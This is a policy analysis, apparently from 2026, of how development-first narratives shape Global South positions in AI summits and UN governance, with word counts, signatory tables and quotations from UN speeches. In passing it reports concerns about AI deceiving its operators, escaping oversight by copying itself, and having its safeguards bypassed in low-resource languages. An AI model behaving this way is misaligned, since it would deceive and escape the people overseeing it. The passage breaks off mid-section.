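# How development-first narratives shape Global South positions on AI risk governance

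## The forums, the two agendas and how a narrative can change a position

International AI governance consists of the agreements, standards and institutions through which governments try to steer how people build and use artificial intelligence. Governments held their first summit on the dangers of advanced AI in November 2023, and the United Nations opened a regular meeting on AI rules only in July 2026. In both forums, many developing countries ask first for access to the technology, skills, computing power and a vote on the rules. They mention the dangers of the most capable systems later in their speeches, if at all.

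Diplomats often use "Global South" as a political label for the developing countries of Africa, Asia, Latin America and Oceania. The label covers countries as different as Singapore and Burundi, so their governments can't be expected to share a single position. It is unclear whether the emphasis on development changes what these governments say, sign and build.

### The actors

The largest bloc is the G77, which 77 developing countries founded at the UN in 1964. It now has 134 members and often speaks as "the G77 and China", because China backs the group but does not consider itself a member. Its diplomats negotiate from one agreed text, which has to suit oil exporters, island states and very poor countries. Tony Oweke, who wrote the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* in June 2026, had earlier represented all 134 members in the UN's negotiations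 on AI.

The African Union has 55 member states and, since 2023, a permanent seat in the G20 group of large economies. BRICS began as a group of Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa and has since admitted Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran, the United Arab Emirates and Indonesia. India and Brazil belong to both BRICS and the G77 and also have influence of their own. India hosted the AI summit of February 2026, and Brazil chaired BRICS in 2025. China is harder to classify because it presents itself as a developing country but also builds and exports advanced AI. When it offers help to poorer states, it does so partly as a supplier.

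These memberships overlap, so an Ethiopian diplomat may speak for Ethiopia, the African Union, BRICS or the G77, and may take a different position for each.

### The AI summits and the UN process

The AI summits started at Bletchley Park in Britain and move to a new host each time. The host picks the guests, the title and most of the topics, and the declarations are not legally binding. At the UN, all 193 member states can take part, and each has one vote in the General Assembly. According to the United Nations, a single Assembly resolution created both the UN Scientific Panel, whose 40 experts assess the evidence on AI, and the Global Dialogue, where the Panel presents its yearly report. Guterres (2026), the UN Secretary-General, promised that the Panel would let all states engage "on an equal footing", whatever their technological capacity.

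That promise answers a grievance about exclusion. *Governing AI for Humanity* (2024), a report by the UN High-level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence, examined seven prominent AI initiatives outside the UN and found that seven countries had joined all of them, while 118, mainly in the Global South, had joined none. In July 2026, Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026) gave 118 as the number of countries outside the major discussions on AI governance. If this is the 2024 count, it is out of date, because it predates both the New Delhi summit and the Global Dialogue. The count also left out UNESCO's 2021 recommendation on AI ethics and two General Assembly resolutions. It shows that 118 countries were outside a sample of smaller groups in 2024, which is a real complaint but a narrower one than speakers tend to make.

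The main meetings run as follows:

- November 2023: AI Safety Summit, Bletchley Park
- May 2024: AI Seoul Summit
- February 2025: AI Action Summit, Paris
- February 2026: AI Impact Summit, New Delhi
- 6–7 July 2026: first Global Dialogue, Geneva
- July 2026: founding of WAICO, the China-led AI cooperation organisation, in Shanghai
- 23 November 2026: Bridgetown Special Summit on AI Safety, Barbados
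- May 2027: second Global Dialogue, New York
- June 2027: next AI summit in the Bletchley series, Geneva

The May 2027 date comes from CADE, a civil-society project on digital policy. Barbados hosted the Bridgetown meeting jointly with the UN, according to Xinhua's *Frontier models not only route to AI capacity* (2026). Only the Bletchley and Bridgetown meetings in this list have "safety" in their titles. Barbados is a small island state and a member of the G77, so its role as co-host counts against the view that AI safety is a purely northern concern.

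### The frontier-risk agenda

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The frontier-risk agenda is policy aimed at the severe dangers these systems might bring: help with making weapons, large cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the systems.

Its supporters argue that no one can rule out serious harm from AI. In July 2026, Yoshua Bengio, the Canadian computer scientist who co-chairs the UN Scientific Panel, pointed to growing evidence of deceptive behaviour by AI. He concluded that science cannot guarantee that more capable AI "will not cause catastrophic harm", whether on its own or in the hands of malicious users (UN News, 2026). Such harm would cross borders. Someone abroad could use a frontier model to plan an attack that disables the banks or power grid of a country with no data centre, and no regulation of that country's home market would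 prevent it. Only the few companies that build these models, and the governments with authority over them, can address the risk at its source.

This has led to demands that the law require testing before release. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and raised the possibility of an international oversight body. Some supporters go further and want pacing, which means deliberately slowing frontier development so that safeguards can keep up. They see themselves as protecting poor countries as well as rich ones.

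### The development-first narrative

In the development-first narrative, growth, access and inclusion are the main purpose of AI governance, and risk control must serve them. The World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026) is one of the fullest statements of this narrative. It describes development progress as having slowed to its weakest pace in 75 years, and AI as "a rare path to greater prosperity". Earlier technological revolutions left much of the developing world behind, and the Bank wants to avoid a repeat. It puts much of its hope in "small AI", meaning cheap tools that reach people by text message, voice call or basic phone, even where electricity and internet access are limited. Health workers, farmers and teachers already use AI to screen patients, forecast weather and plan lessons.

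Supporters of this view also reject the idea that poorer countries should simply adopt what others have made. The World Bank warns these countries against depending on any single supplier. Global Issues' *Africa needs its own AI solutions, not borrowed ones, says expert* (2026) reports that Girmaw Abebe Tadesse, a member of the UN Scientific Panel, thinks African countries should identify the problems they want to solve before choosing the technology. Tadesse leads Microsoft's AI for Good Lab in Kenya, so support for African priorities comes from industry as well as from ministries.

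Governments that put development first can still care about harm. The two agendas differ mostly in whether they focus on model risk, the danger from what a system can do, or deployment risk, the danger from how and where people use it. A model that works well in English may give a nurse bad advice in her own language. The UN Innovation Network's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, which summarises the Panel's work on the subject, reports that users can also get round a model's safety protections more easily in some languages with little training data. For a health ministry, testing models in local languages is therefore both a development project and a safety measure.

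The Panel tried to combine the two agendas in November 2026. It advised countries to build narrow systems or adapt openly available models while others put guardrails on frontier models, and concluded that countries could in this way "sidestep many AI risks", as Xinhua quoted it. That seems right for much deployment risk, since a program that recognises diseased maize will not plan a cyberattack. But running only such programs does not protect a country from an attack planned elsewhere, which is presumably why the Panel asked for the guardrails too. The Panel also regards the economy-wide productivity gains from frontier models as still uncertain. If it is right, a country loses less by going without these models than some of its diplomats fear.

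### The AI divide in figures

The advice comes from the Panel's brief *AI Capacity-Building*, which also quantifies the divide. About two billion people, 24% of the world's population, were offline in 2026. In the second quarter of that year, generative AI, which produces text, images or code on request, had reached 28.8% of working-age people in the Global North and 16.2% in the Global South. Boechat (2026) reported both figures in *UN Panel Urges Global South Countries to build AI Systems*.

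The offline figure matches the count by ITU (2026), the UN's telecommunications agency, which puts 76% of people online, up from 74% a year earlier. In high-income countries, 93% of people use the internet, compared with 32% in low-income countries, as 王 (2026) reported from Geneva in *国际电信联盟：2026年全球网民约63亿*. 5G networks reach 86% of people in high-income countries and 4% in low-income countries.

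The percentages for AI use are almost certainly Microsoft's. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *微软报告：全球劳动年龄人口AI采用率2026Q2达18.8%，环比增长1%* (2026) gives the same two numbers from the company's report on those months. Microsoft estimates the share of people aged 15 to 64 who used a generative AI product in the period, as it explains in Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026). It starts from anonymised data that its own products send back, then adjusts for devices, internet access and population. Someone in Lagos who uses a rival's chatbot on a cheap phone probably enters the estimate only through those adjustments. So the levels are rough. The trend is more useful, and Microsoft (2026) gives the two earlier points:

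| Period | Global North | Global South | Gap (percentage points) | North ÷ South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half of 2025 | 22.9% | 13.1% | 9.8 | 1.75 |
| Second half of 2025 | 24.7% | 14.1% | 10.6 | 1.75 |
| January–March 2026 | 27.5% | 15.4% | 12.1 | 1.79 |
| April–June 2026 | 28.8% | 16.2% | 12.6 | 1.78 |

Microsoft describes the gap as widening, and in percentage points it is. But the ratio between the two sides has hardly changed, because use grew by about a quarter on both. Speakers can therefore quote this table honestly to show either that the South is falling behind or that it is keeping pace.

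The averages also do not show how much AI use varies within the Global South. The United Arab Emirates, at 70.1%, and Singapore, at 64.3%, have the highest use in the world, and both are members of the G77. The figure for the United States is 33.0%.

Using AI also does not mean a country can govern it. Global Issues, reporting on the Panel's July 2026 findings, said that fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. Richer countries have gaps too. Boechat cites figures showing that 83% of OECD members, which are mostly wealthy, have a body responsible for AI in the public sector, but only 39% require a risk assessment before deployment.

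### Four ways a narrative could shape a position

A government's position here includes its votes, signatures, laws and budgets as well as its speeches. The development-first narrative could affect any of these, most plainly through the choice of topics. Delegations are small and meetings are short, so when organisers build a meeting around development, the time goes to computing power and skills, and nobody raises frontier risk. The planned format of the Global Dialogue, which diplomats discussed at the United Nations, included AI divides, access to applications, high-performance computing and open models among the themes. Up to two discussions would run at the same time, so a one-person delegation would have to choose between them. If the narrative works this way, governments that are silent on frontier risk at a development meeting should speak about it readily when a host puts it on the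 agenda, and silence at a safety summit would need another explanation.

Governments can also make development a condition of agreement. They might accept testing rules, for example, in return for money, computing power or seats on the body that writes the tests. If this mechanism is at work, speeches and drafts should explicitly link agreement to these benefits, and the government should sign once the other side has delivered them. A government that received the concession and still refused would be evidence against the mechanism, as would one that signed without any concession. Such bargains face a practical obstacle because the financing options for capacity-building that the Secretary-General has proposed to the United Nations are voluntary. Accepting binding duties in exchange for voluntary money is risky, and a sensible negotiator may hold out for that reason alone.

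Coalition membership may also shape a state's position. The G77's members differ in wealth, alliances and how much AI they already use, but nearly all of them can support a demand for access and training. The same appeal brings rivals together outside the G77. Digital Watch's *Panel Discussion AI & Cybersecurity*, which covers a session at the New Delhi summit, records that fourteen countries, including India and China, have nominated institutions to an international capacity-building network. Nominating an institution commits a country to little, so this shows that the appeal is broad, not that it is strong. Comparing states' joint and individual statements would help show whether the coalition constrains them. If members back frontier-risk measures individually while the bloc's text leaves the subject out, the coalition is holding them to the topics they share. If their individual statements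 also leave it out, the bloc's text reflects its members' views.

The narrative may also make some offers of help more attractive than others. A minister who sees AI as a route to growth will prefer a training centre or a free model to a seminar on testing for dangerous capabilities, and may come to trust whoever provided it. China's offers, including WAICO, are the obvious place to test this. Recipients would have to shift their stance on frontier risk after accepting help, and by more than the size of the help would predict. Acceptance alone would not be enough evidence, since almost any government would accept.

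### The rival explanation

A sceptic could accept that governments use development-first narratives but deny that these narratives shape their positions. On this view, governments act on their interests and alliances, then cite development as the justification. A government that wants Chinese data centres, American chips or few restrictions on its own technology companies would take the same position anyway, and it talks about inclusion because that sounds better. If the sceptic is right, a government's positions on AI should follow its trade, loans, security ties and votes on unrelated matters, and should change when it changes allies, while its speeches stay the same.

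Interest and narrative often predict the same position. A country without computing power has an interest in asking for it, and would ask with or without a narrative. Cases where the two predict different positions are more informative. If a country acquires large data centres and AI companies but still talks as if it had none, while its votes and laws follow its new interests, the talk was a justification. If two countries with similar incomes, suppliers and allies take different positions because their governments understand AI differently, that would be strong evidence that the narrative shapes positions. A government that calls risk rules premature in Geneva but writes them into its own law probably has a bargaining reason for what it says in Geneva.

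The influence of narratives can't be fully separated from that of interests, because a narrative can change what officials take their interests to be. Finance ministry officials who have come to see AI as a source of growth will count computing power as a gain and safety testing as a cost, and will sincerely call the result the national interest. Timing helps a little in separating the two, since the language of development may have shaped the deals if it came before them, but probably didn't if it appeared afterwards.

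Throughout this report, acts that require a government to give something up deserve more weight than acts that don't. When the General Assembly approved the UN Scientific Panel's members in February 2026, the South Centre (2026), a think tank of developing countries, counted 117 votes in favour, two against and two abstentions. The other 72 of the 193 member states recorded no position, and most of the 117 gave up nothing by voting yes. A budget line, a law that binds a country's own companies or a vote against an ally is much better evidence of what a government believes.

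## Summit declarations from Bletchley to New Delhi

Signing an AI summit declaration commits a government to little, so the declarations show less about any one government than about what a large group of states would agree to in public at the time. Governments talked about safety at Bletchley in 2023 and had stopped by 2026, when India became the first host from the Global South. The usual account leaves out that most of this shift had happened by Paris in 2025, and that a number of developing countries had already signed the strongest statements on frontier risk.

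### What governments put their names to

*The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023) warns of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, whether deliberate or accidental, and names cybersecurity and biotechnology as the main concerns. It places a special responsibility on the companies and others who build such models. It briefly mentions development several times, including the UN's Sustainable Development Goals, but refers to developing countries in only one sentence, which welcomes policies that could help them build AI capacity.

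The Seoul summit of May 2024 produced two main texts. Leaders of ten countries and the EU issued the short, general *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (UK government, 2024). A day later, ministers from 27 countries and the EU agreed on a longer statement, which Australia's Department of Industry reproduced in *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). This statement covers frontier risk in more detail than any other text compared here. The ministers recognised that a model might help non-state groups obtain chemical or biological weapons, or might escape human oversight through deception or by copying itself without permission. They also planned to work out the thresholds at which such risks become severe and to have proposals ready for the Paris summit.

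The Paris statement does not mention those thresholds, at least in the version in Digital Watch's *AI Action Summit* (2025). It lists six priorities, starting with AI accessibility. The participants praised Bletchley and Seoul for their work on safety, but the only risks they promised to keep addressing were those to information integrity.

The New Delhi declaration, which India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with its list of signatories, is mostly about affordable access, skills, science and energy use. Its section on "Secure and Trusted AI" is three sentences long and does not mention weapons, loss of control or catastrophe. The change from "safe" to "secure" matters because security usually refers mainly to protection against attackers, such as people who steal a model or tamper with it, while safety also covers harm that the system causes without any attacker, such as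 deceiving the people who run it. But the governments left both terms undefined, and some of them may have read "secure" broadly.

### Counting the words

*For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), from the think tank Carnegie India, reports 15 references to "AI safety" in the Bletchley declaration, 14 in Seoul's, 6 in Paris's and none in New Delhi's. Those figures are roughly right for all uses of "safe" and "safety", but the phrase "AI safety" itself occurs 4, 7, 2 and 0 times. Reaching 14 for Seoul also requires counting the title and the word "safeguards".

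The counts below come from a recount of the originals that leaves out titles and adds some other words. Rates per 1,000 words are in parentheses.

| | Bletchley 2023 | Seoul (leaders) 2024 | Paris 2025 | New Delhi 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approximate length in words | 1,135 | 680 | 790 | 890 |
| safe, safety | 15 (13.2) | 12 (17.6) | 6 (7.6) | 0 |
| risk | 18 (15.9) | 4 (5.9) | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
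| inclusive, inclusion, inclusivity | 6 (5.3) | 5 (7.4) | 4 (5.1) | 0 |
| access, accessible, accessibility | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 8 (9.0) |
| development, in any sense | 5 (4.4) | 7 (10.3) | 7 (8.9) | 12 (13.5) |
| development, economic or social | 4 (3.5) | 2 (2.9) | 2 (2.5) | 2 (2.2) |
| "developing countries" | 1 (0.9) | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 0 |
| voluntary | 0 | 0 | 1 (1.3) | 10 (11.2) |

(The row for economic or social development leaves out the name of the OECD. Neither development row counts the abbreviation "SDGs".)

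Relative to length, however, "safe" and "safety" appear more often in the Seoul leaders' text than in the Bletchley one. The large drop came in the text from the Paris summit, which France hosted. By then, "risk" had almost disappeared too.

The row for "development" shows how such counts can mislead. The word appears more often in the New Delhi declaration, but ten of its twelve uses are in phrases like "workforce development" or "research and development", and it refers to economic development no more often than before. More surprisingly, "inclusive" disappeared along with "safe", and the first declaration from a host in the Global South does not contain the words "developing countries". The words that became more common were "access" and "voluntary".

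Word counts also give the name of a past "AI Safety Summit" the same weight as a promise to test models, and they can't show who asked for a word or who objected to it. The results depend on which document is counted. The ministers in Seoul used "risk" more than twenty times, so counting their statement instead of the leaders' would remove most of the apparent fall after Bletchley. A declaration on AI that uses neither "safe" nor "risk" is harder to explain away. Each of the three earlier declarations used both words, so the omission was probably deliberate.

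### Who signed

The next table lists the developing countries behind each text, taken here as the members of the G77 plus China and Mexico.

| Text | Signatories | Developing countries among them |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley | 28 countries and the EU | Brazil, Chile, China, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Seoul, leaders | 10 countries and the EU | Singapore |
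| Seoul, ministers | 27 countries and the EU | Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Nigeria, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, United Arab Emirates |
| Paris | 57 countries, the African Union Commission and others | Brazil, Chile, China, Djibouti, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Mexico, Morocco, Nigeria, Rwanda, Senegal, Singapore, South Africa, Thailand, United Arab Emirates, Uruguay |
| New Delhi | 90 countries, the EU and IFAD | Bangladesh, Bhutan, Bolivia, Botswana, Brazil, Cambodia, Chile, China, Colombia, Costa Rica, Cuba, Egypt, Ethiopia, Fiji, Gambia, Guatemala, Guyana, India, Indonesia, Iran, Kenya, Maldives, Mauritius, Mexico, Morocco, Mozambique, Myanmar, Nepal, Oman, Paraguay, Peru, Philippines, Rwanda, Saudi Arabia, Senegal, Seychelles, Singapore, Sri Lanka, Suriname, Tajikistan, Tanzania, Trinidad and Tobago, United Arab Emirates |

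As this table shows, Global South countries have been willing to discuss frontier risk. Twelve of the 28 countries at Bletchley were developing countries, and they all signed the warning about catastrophic harm. Chile, India, Indonesia, Kenya, Rwanda, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates endorsed a text at every summit, including the ministers' statement in Seoul. India therefore endorsed language on biological weapons and self-copying models in May 2024, but the declaration from the summit it hosted 21 months later mentioned neither.

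These governments may hold both views, or they may not feel strongly about either and sign what the host offers. The second explanation is plausible because signing commits them to so little. Either way, an emphasis on development did not stop them from endorsing frontier-risk language when asked to. That fits the idea that the narrative mainly affects the choice of topics, and is evidence against the idea that these governments object to discussing frontier risk.

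The complaint about exclusion has some basis even within the summits, because only some of the countries that signed the general declaration joined the discussions on testing. On the second day at Bletchley, ten countries and the EU met ten AI companies and issued a separate statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023). The same ten countries and the EU later issued the Seoul leaders' declaration. Singapore was the only G77 member among them. India, Brazil, Kenya and Nigeria had agreed that frontier AI might be catastrophic for everyone, but they were not in the group working out how to test it.

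Nigeria signed at the first three summits but is missing from the New Delhi list, as are South Africa and the African Union Commission, which both signed in Paris. These absences are hard to interpret. The missing signatories are unlikely to have objected to affordable AI, and an absent official or a slow approval at home would be enough to keep a country off the list. The New Delhi list is the longest of any summit in the series, and many speakers praised it in the name of the G77, but it includes only 41 of the G77's 134 members and 12 of the African Union's 55.

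Reports also differ on how many countries and organisations joined the declaration, mostly because of their dates. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026), from the state broadcaster, gave a total of 88 on 21 February 2026. India's IT minister had broken this down as 86 countries and two organisations, according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala then joined, bringing the total to 91 by 24 February, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). An intermediate list of 89, in the Embassy of India in Belgrade's *AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (2026), includes Bangladesh but not Costa Rica, Guatemala or Colombia, so Colombia was evidently the 92nd.

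The correct final figure is 90 countries and two organisations, the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development (IFAD). The South Centre's *Leading Global AI Governance from Outcomes to Impact* (2026) gives 92 countries, which is slightly too high. Singh and colleagues count the two organisations twice by giving 92 countries plus the EU and IFAD. They also give both 57 and 58 countries for Paris, perhaps because Estonia appears twice on the list.

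### What the New Delhi declaration commits anyone to

India organised the summit's preparation through seven working groups and chaired all of them, each with foreign co-chairs, as the Carnegie Endowment's *Global Technology Summit Innovation Dialogue 2025 Report* describes. They dealt with:

- sharing AI resources more widely ("democratization")
- economic growth and social good
- safe and trusted AI
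- science
- inclusion for social empowerment
- human capital
- resilience, innovation and efficiency

The declaration has a section for each group. Most sections begin with a paragraph of principle and then refer to something the group produced, such as guidelines or an online platform. The usual verb is "take note", which occurs six times and, in diplomatic usage, acknowledges that a document exists without endorsing it. The text contains no sums of money, deadlines or duties, so it is hard to see how a signatory could break it.

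The Charter for the Democratic Diffusion of AI comes closest to what developing countries usually ask for. It is a voluntary framework for widening access to basic AI resources and supporting innovation that suits local needs. Singh and colleagues count 25 countries and organisations that endorsed it, while *India AI Summit*, by the Indian think tank CPPR, gives 22 countries. So even on access, roughly three-quarters of the declaration's signatories only took note of the charter. CPPR also counts 24 countries behind the principles on reskilling workers, and 20 countries plus UNICEF behind an alliance on inclusion. CPPR rightly sees an advantage in this voluntary design, because nearly 100 countries could take part without having to agree on one binding text. But the same design makes participation weak evidence of what a country supports.

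Companies made their own promises in the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. Singh and colleagues report thirteen signatories, including Amazon, Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and India's Sarvam AI. The companies agreed to publish, by the next summit, anonymised, aggregated findings on how people use their systems, according to The Asia Group's *The Big Picture*. They also agreed to improve testing across languages and cultures. This includes working with governments on "datasets, benchmarks, and expertise" for under-represented languages, as quoted in Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit*. The South Centre expects companies to report progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, which is itself voluntary.

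Fortune's *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (2026) listed these two promises under "A pair of safety commitments". That label is generous, because neither promise concerns dangerous capabilities. Testing in more languages could make models safer, but the stated aim is for the systems to work well. In Seoul, by comparison, sixteen companies had signed Frontier AI Safety Commitments.

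### Why "safety" dropped out

India picked the summit's title, pillars and chairs, which gave it a lot of control over the subject matter. Singh and colleagues write that India set out to move beyond frontier AI and its risks towards practical uses and the views of the Global South. This is the clearest case in the summit series of a development-first narrative changing an agenda.

A desire to replace safety with development doesn't fully explain the declaration's wording. India's own working group was called "Safe and Trusted AI" and proposed a shared safety commons, but the heading in the declaration became "Secure and Trusted AI". Similarly, "Inclusion for Social Empowerment" became "Access for Social Empowerment". A government that wanted to put development in place of safety had good reason to keep "inclusion", so some other pressure probably influenced the changes.

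The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) is a revised draft that officials circulated to EU delegations on 10 February, six days before the summit opened. It is almost identical to the final text and already contains "Secure and Trusted AI". Governments had therefore settled the language before most participants reached New Delhi, and discussions at the summit cannot have caused the change.

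The pressure most likely came from the United States. It had refused to sign the Paris statement, whose title contains the word "Inclusive", and its vice-president used the Paris summit to argue for opportunity over regulation. In June 2025 it turned its AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. At New Delhi it rejected any global governance of AI but signed the declaration, which contains neither "safety" nor "inclusion". India had its own reasons to want the US signature. Fortune reports that India joined Pax Silica, a US-led alliance on chip supply chains, on the sidelines of the summit. This does not prove that American diplomats removed the words, but US pressure would explain both omissions, and the development-first narrative does not.

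Britain, by contrast, declined to sign the Paris statement partly because it thought the text was too weak on national security, so its refusal was not a call for less attention to AI's dangers. But days later it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. By 2026 the British, American and Indian governments could all use the word "security".

France should get more of the credit or blame than it usually does. *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) describes the New Delhi summit as a continuation of Paris, where the organisers had already moved from governance and safety towards innovation and national champions. Word counts support this account. India shares some responsibility because it co-chaired the Paris summit, but the main host was a rich European country.

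A broad text is also easier to sign. The signatories grew from 28 countries at Bletchley to 90 at New Delhi, including Russia, Iran and the whole G7. Any sentence about thresholds or testing would have given some country a reason not to sign. Another host seeking the same signatories in 2026 would probably have had to cut much the same language. India's choice shows more in what it added instead, which was access, skills and cheap, efficient systems.

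### The argument over the summits

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, wrote a month before the New Delhi summit that the original vision of a safety summit had "diluted over time". Its researchers worry that voluntary promises create an illusion of progress while companies carry on as before. But they do not want to return to Bletchley either, because they think the earlier undertakings covered a narrow band of future risks and neglected labour, competition and children's safety. Research ICT Africa's *The India AI Impact Summit established an AI governance agenda* similarly criticises safety talks that focus on frontier risks and ignore harms already present in Africa, such as targeted hate. It also calls the New Delhi commitments "operationally thin". These critics want firmer rules, but mostly on deployment risk, so their criticism should not be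 read as support for the frontier-risk agenda.

Others object to who was included. Alanoca and Okolo report that Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, criticised the dates for clashing with Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan. Nelson also pointed out that organisers left civil society out of the main discussions on the day the heads of the big technology companies attended. Her panel, the only one made up entirely of women, got the last session of the last day in a distant room. Alanoca and Okolo conclude that corporations had captured much of the agenda. The early draft shows that governments had finished the declaration before the executives arrived, so that day's discussions can't have shaped it, though companies may well have lobbied earlier. Corporate influence is easier to see in the companies' own commitments, which require little of them and may help them sell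 to more people.

Defenders answer that the earlier summits had a worse problem. The South Centre argues that the growing number of high-level AI events has pushed many developing countries' priorities to the margins, and that New Delhi showed how to put them at the centre. Nelson herself welcomed New Delhi as the first summit in the series that was not invitation-only. Singh and colleagues treat the list of signatories as proof that a country of the Global South can set terms that the major powers accept, though Carnegie India worked with one of the summit's working groups and so is not a neutral judge. People at the summit may also have talked about safety more than the declaration suggests. *Notes from the AI Governance Center*, published by the privacy professionals' association IAPP, found so much interest in cooperation and shared tools that the summit seemed almost a return to Bletchley.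 IndiaAI's *Key Outcomes* lists a document on AI and child safety.

The defence is strongest on legitimacy. Rules for a technology that affects everyone will be hard to enforce if a few invited governments write them, and a wider meeting is a reasonable place to start. About 600,000 people came to New Delhi and about 100 to Bletchley, but these figures support the defence less than they seem to because New Delhi included a trade exhibition with more than 300 exhibitors. The 90 countries also agreed on a text that commits them to almost nothing, so their number does not make any particular rule on access or risk more legitimate.

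The South Centre proposes carrying the summit's priorities into the UN Scientific Panel and the Global Dialogue, where they could take a firmer form. The declaration makes that harder. DFRLab's *From Delhi to Geneva, what's next for AI governance?* (2026) points out that it mentions neither body, although the first Global Dialogue was less than five months away and the signatories in Paris had expressly reaffirmed their commitment to both.

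## What governments said at the United Nations in 2026

A government writes declarations jointly with dozens of others but writes its own speeches, so its speeches are a better guide to what it wants to ask for publicly.

The General Debate is the week of speeches by national leaders that opens the UN General Assembly's session each September. In 2026, AI came up in 128 of the 194 statements, up from five in 2022, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). The 2022 debate took place two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so a large rise was to be expected. Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) gives another UN count, in which 135 leaders mentioned AI in 2026 and three did in 2017. The two counts must have used slightly different rules, but both show a large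 rise. Neither shows what the leaders wanted, because a sentence about training teachers counts as much as a warning about loss of control.

### Fewer rules, or a hand in writing them

*What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes eleven governments, including Japan and South Korea. Jahangir and Hendrix seem to have chosen distinctive statements, so the quotations show the range of positions but not how common each one is.

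Nigeria's statement was the most hostile to putting risk first. "We refuse to surrender our technological future to paranoia," said Vice-President Kashim Shettima, speaking for President Bola Tinubu. He accepted that people could use AI to wage war, but weighed this against its uses in health care, education, farming and government. Less than three years earlier, Nigeria had signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of catastrophic harm. The two positions are compatible, since a real danger can be exaggerated, but "paranoia" is a strange word for a concern Nigeria had itself endorsed.

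Argentina's president, Javier Milei, took a similar position for different reasons. He objected to giving officials "the power to limit what everyone else can create", and promised AI companies tax incentives, limited liability and no pre-emptive regulation. This is a libertarian argument that the leader of a rich country could also make. The US president, Donald Trump, went further than either government and called concerns about AI risk a "hoax", according to *Developing nations demand greater say in AI governance* (2026), a Reuters story published by Dunya News. A developing country may therefore reject risk rules for reasons other than the development-first narrative.

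How much a country would lose by being cautious about AI depends on how much growth it expects from the technology, and estimates vary widely. Dunya News reports that the World Bank thinks AI could bring developing countries a century's worth of development in a decade, if they close their gaps in electricity, connectivity and skills. The International Monetary Fund expects AI to add about 4% to sub-Saharan Africa's economy over a decade, or roughly 0.4% a year. A year's delay would be a disaster for Nigeria if the Bank is right, but if the IMF is right, it would cost the country less than an ordinary bad harvest might.

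Other developing countries asked for more rules, provided that they could help write them. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said AI needed rules "that every State has had the opportunity to shape". South Africa's foreign minister, Ronald Lamola, wanted Africa to have "a stake in shaping the rules". Judith Suminwa Tuluka, prime minister of the Democratic Republic of Congo (DR Congo), backed the Global Dialogue and a proposed fund for capacity-building. These governments have little in common with Argentina on regulation, because Milei was arguing against having rules.

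Lamola and Suminwa also connected AI to their countries' minerals, including DR Congo's cobalt. In the passages that Jahangir and Hendrix report, neither speaker offered to accept safety rules in return for anything, though this was the closest any of the quoted speeches came to bargaining. They seem to have wanted investment and local processing, which a mineral exporter would want regardless of its views on frontier AI.

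India put national control first. S. Jaishankar, its external affairs minister, defended "the right of each nation to shape its ecosystem" by developing its own models. He also promised to make AI part of India's partnerships with the Global South, so he spoke for India as a future supplier of AI as well as a developing country. India had taken a similar position at the Security Council a year earlier. In *UNSC Open Debate on ‘Artificial Intelligence and International Peace and Security’*, the Indian diplomat Sibi George (2025) warned against the "stigmatisation of technologies" and said that no one must restrict access for developmental uses, but he supported collective efforts to regulate military AI. India therefore accepts some international limits on AI but objects to those that might affect civilian technology.

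Bangladesh's prime minister, Tarique Rahman, asked for affordable access, training and technology transfer. He did not want "today's digital divide to become tomorrow's artificial intelligence divide". Suminwa had said almost the same thing a day earlier: "The digital divide cannot become an intelligence divide." The two countries are on different continents and have different economies and suppliers, yet their governments had evidently taken up the same phrase. This is decent evidence that a shared narrative shapes how governments talk, but much weaker evidence that it shapes their positions, since both countries would want cheap technology anyway.

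The African Union and the G77 are missing from this range because the General Debate gives speaking slots to states and the European Union, but not to them. Lamola spoke about Africa's interests, but on behalf of South Africa. Brazil traditionally speaks first, but Jahangir and Hendrix mention it only as a co-signer of a declaration on multilateralism and UN reform, together with India, Kenya, Barbados, the EU and others. This puts Brazil among the governments that want the UN to matter, but the declaration is not specifically about AI, so Brazil's view of frontier risk remains unclear.

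### Pakistan's condition for slowing down

Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, told the Security Council on 23 September that Pakistan took seriously the calls to pace frontier AI, but he warned that "pacing must not become a new form of gatekeeping." He meant that a few countries or companies must not use a slowdown to control who gets the technology.

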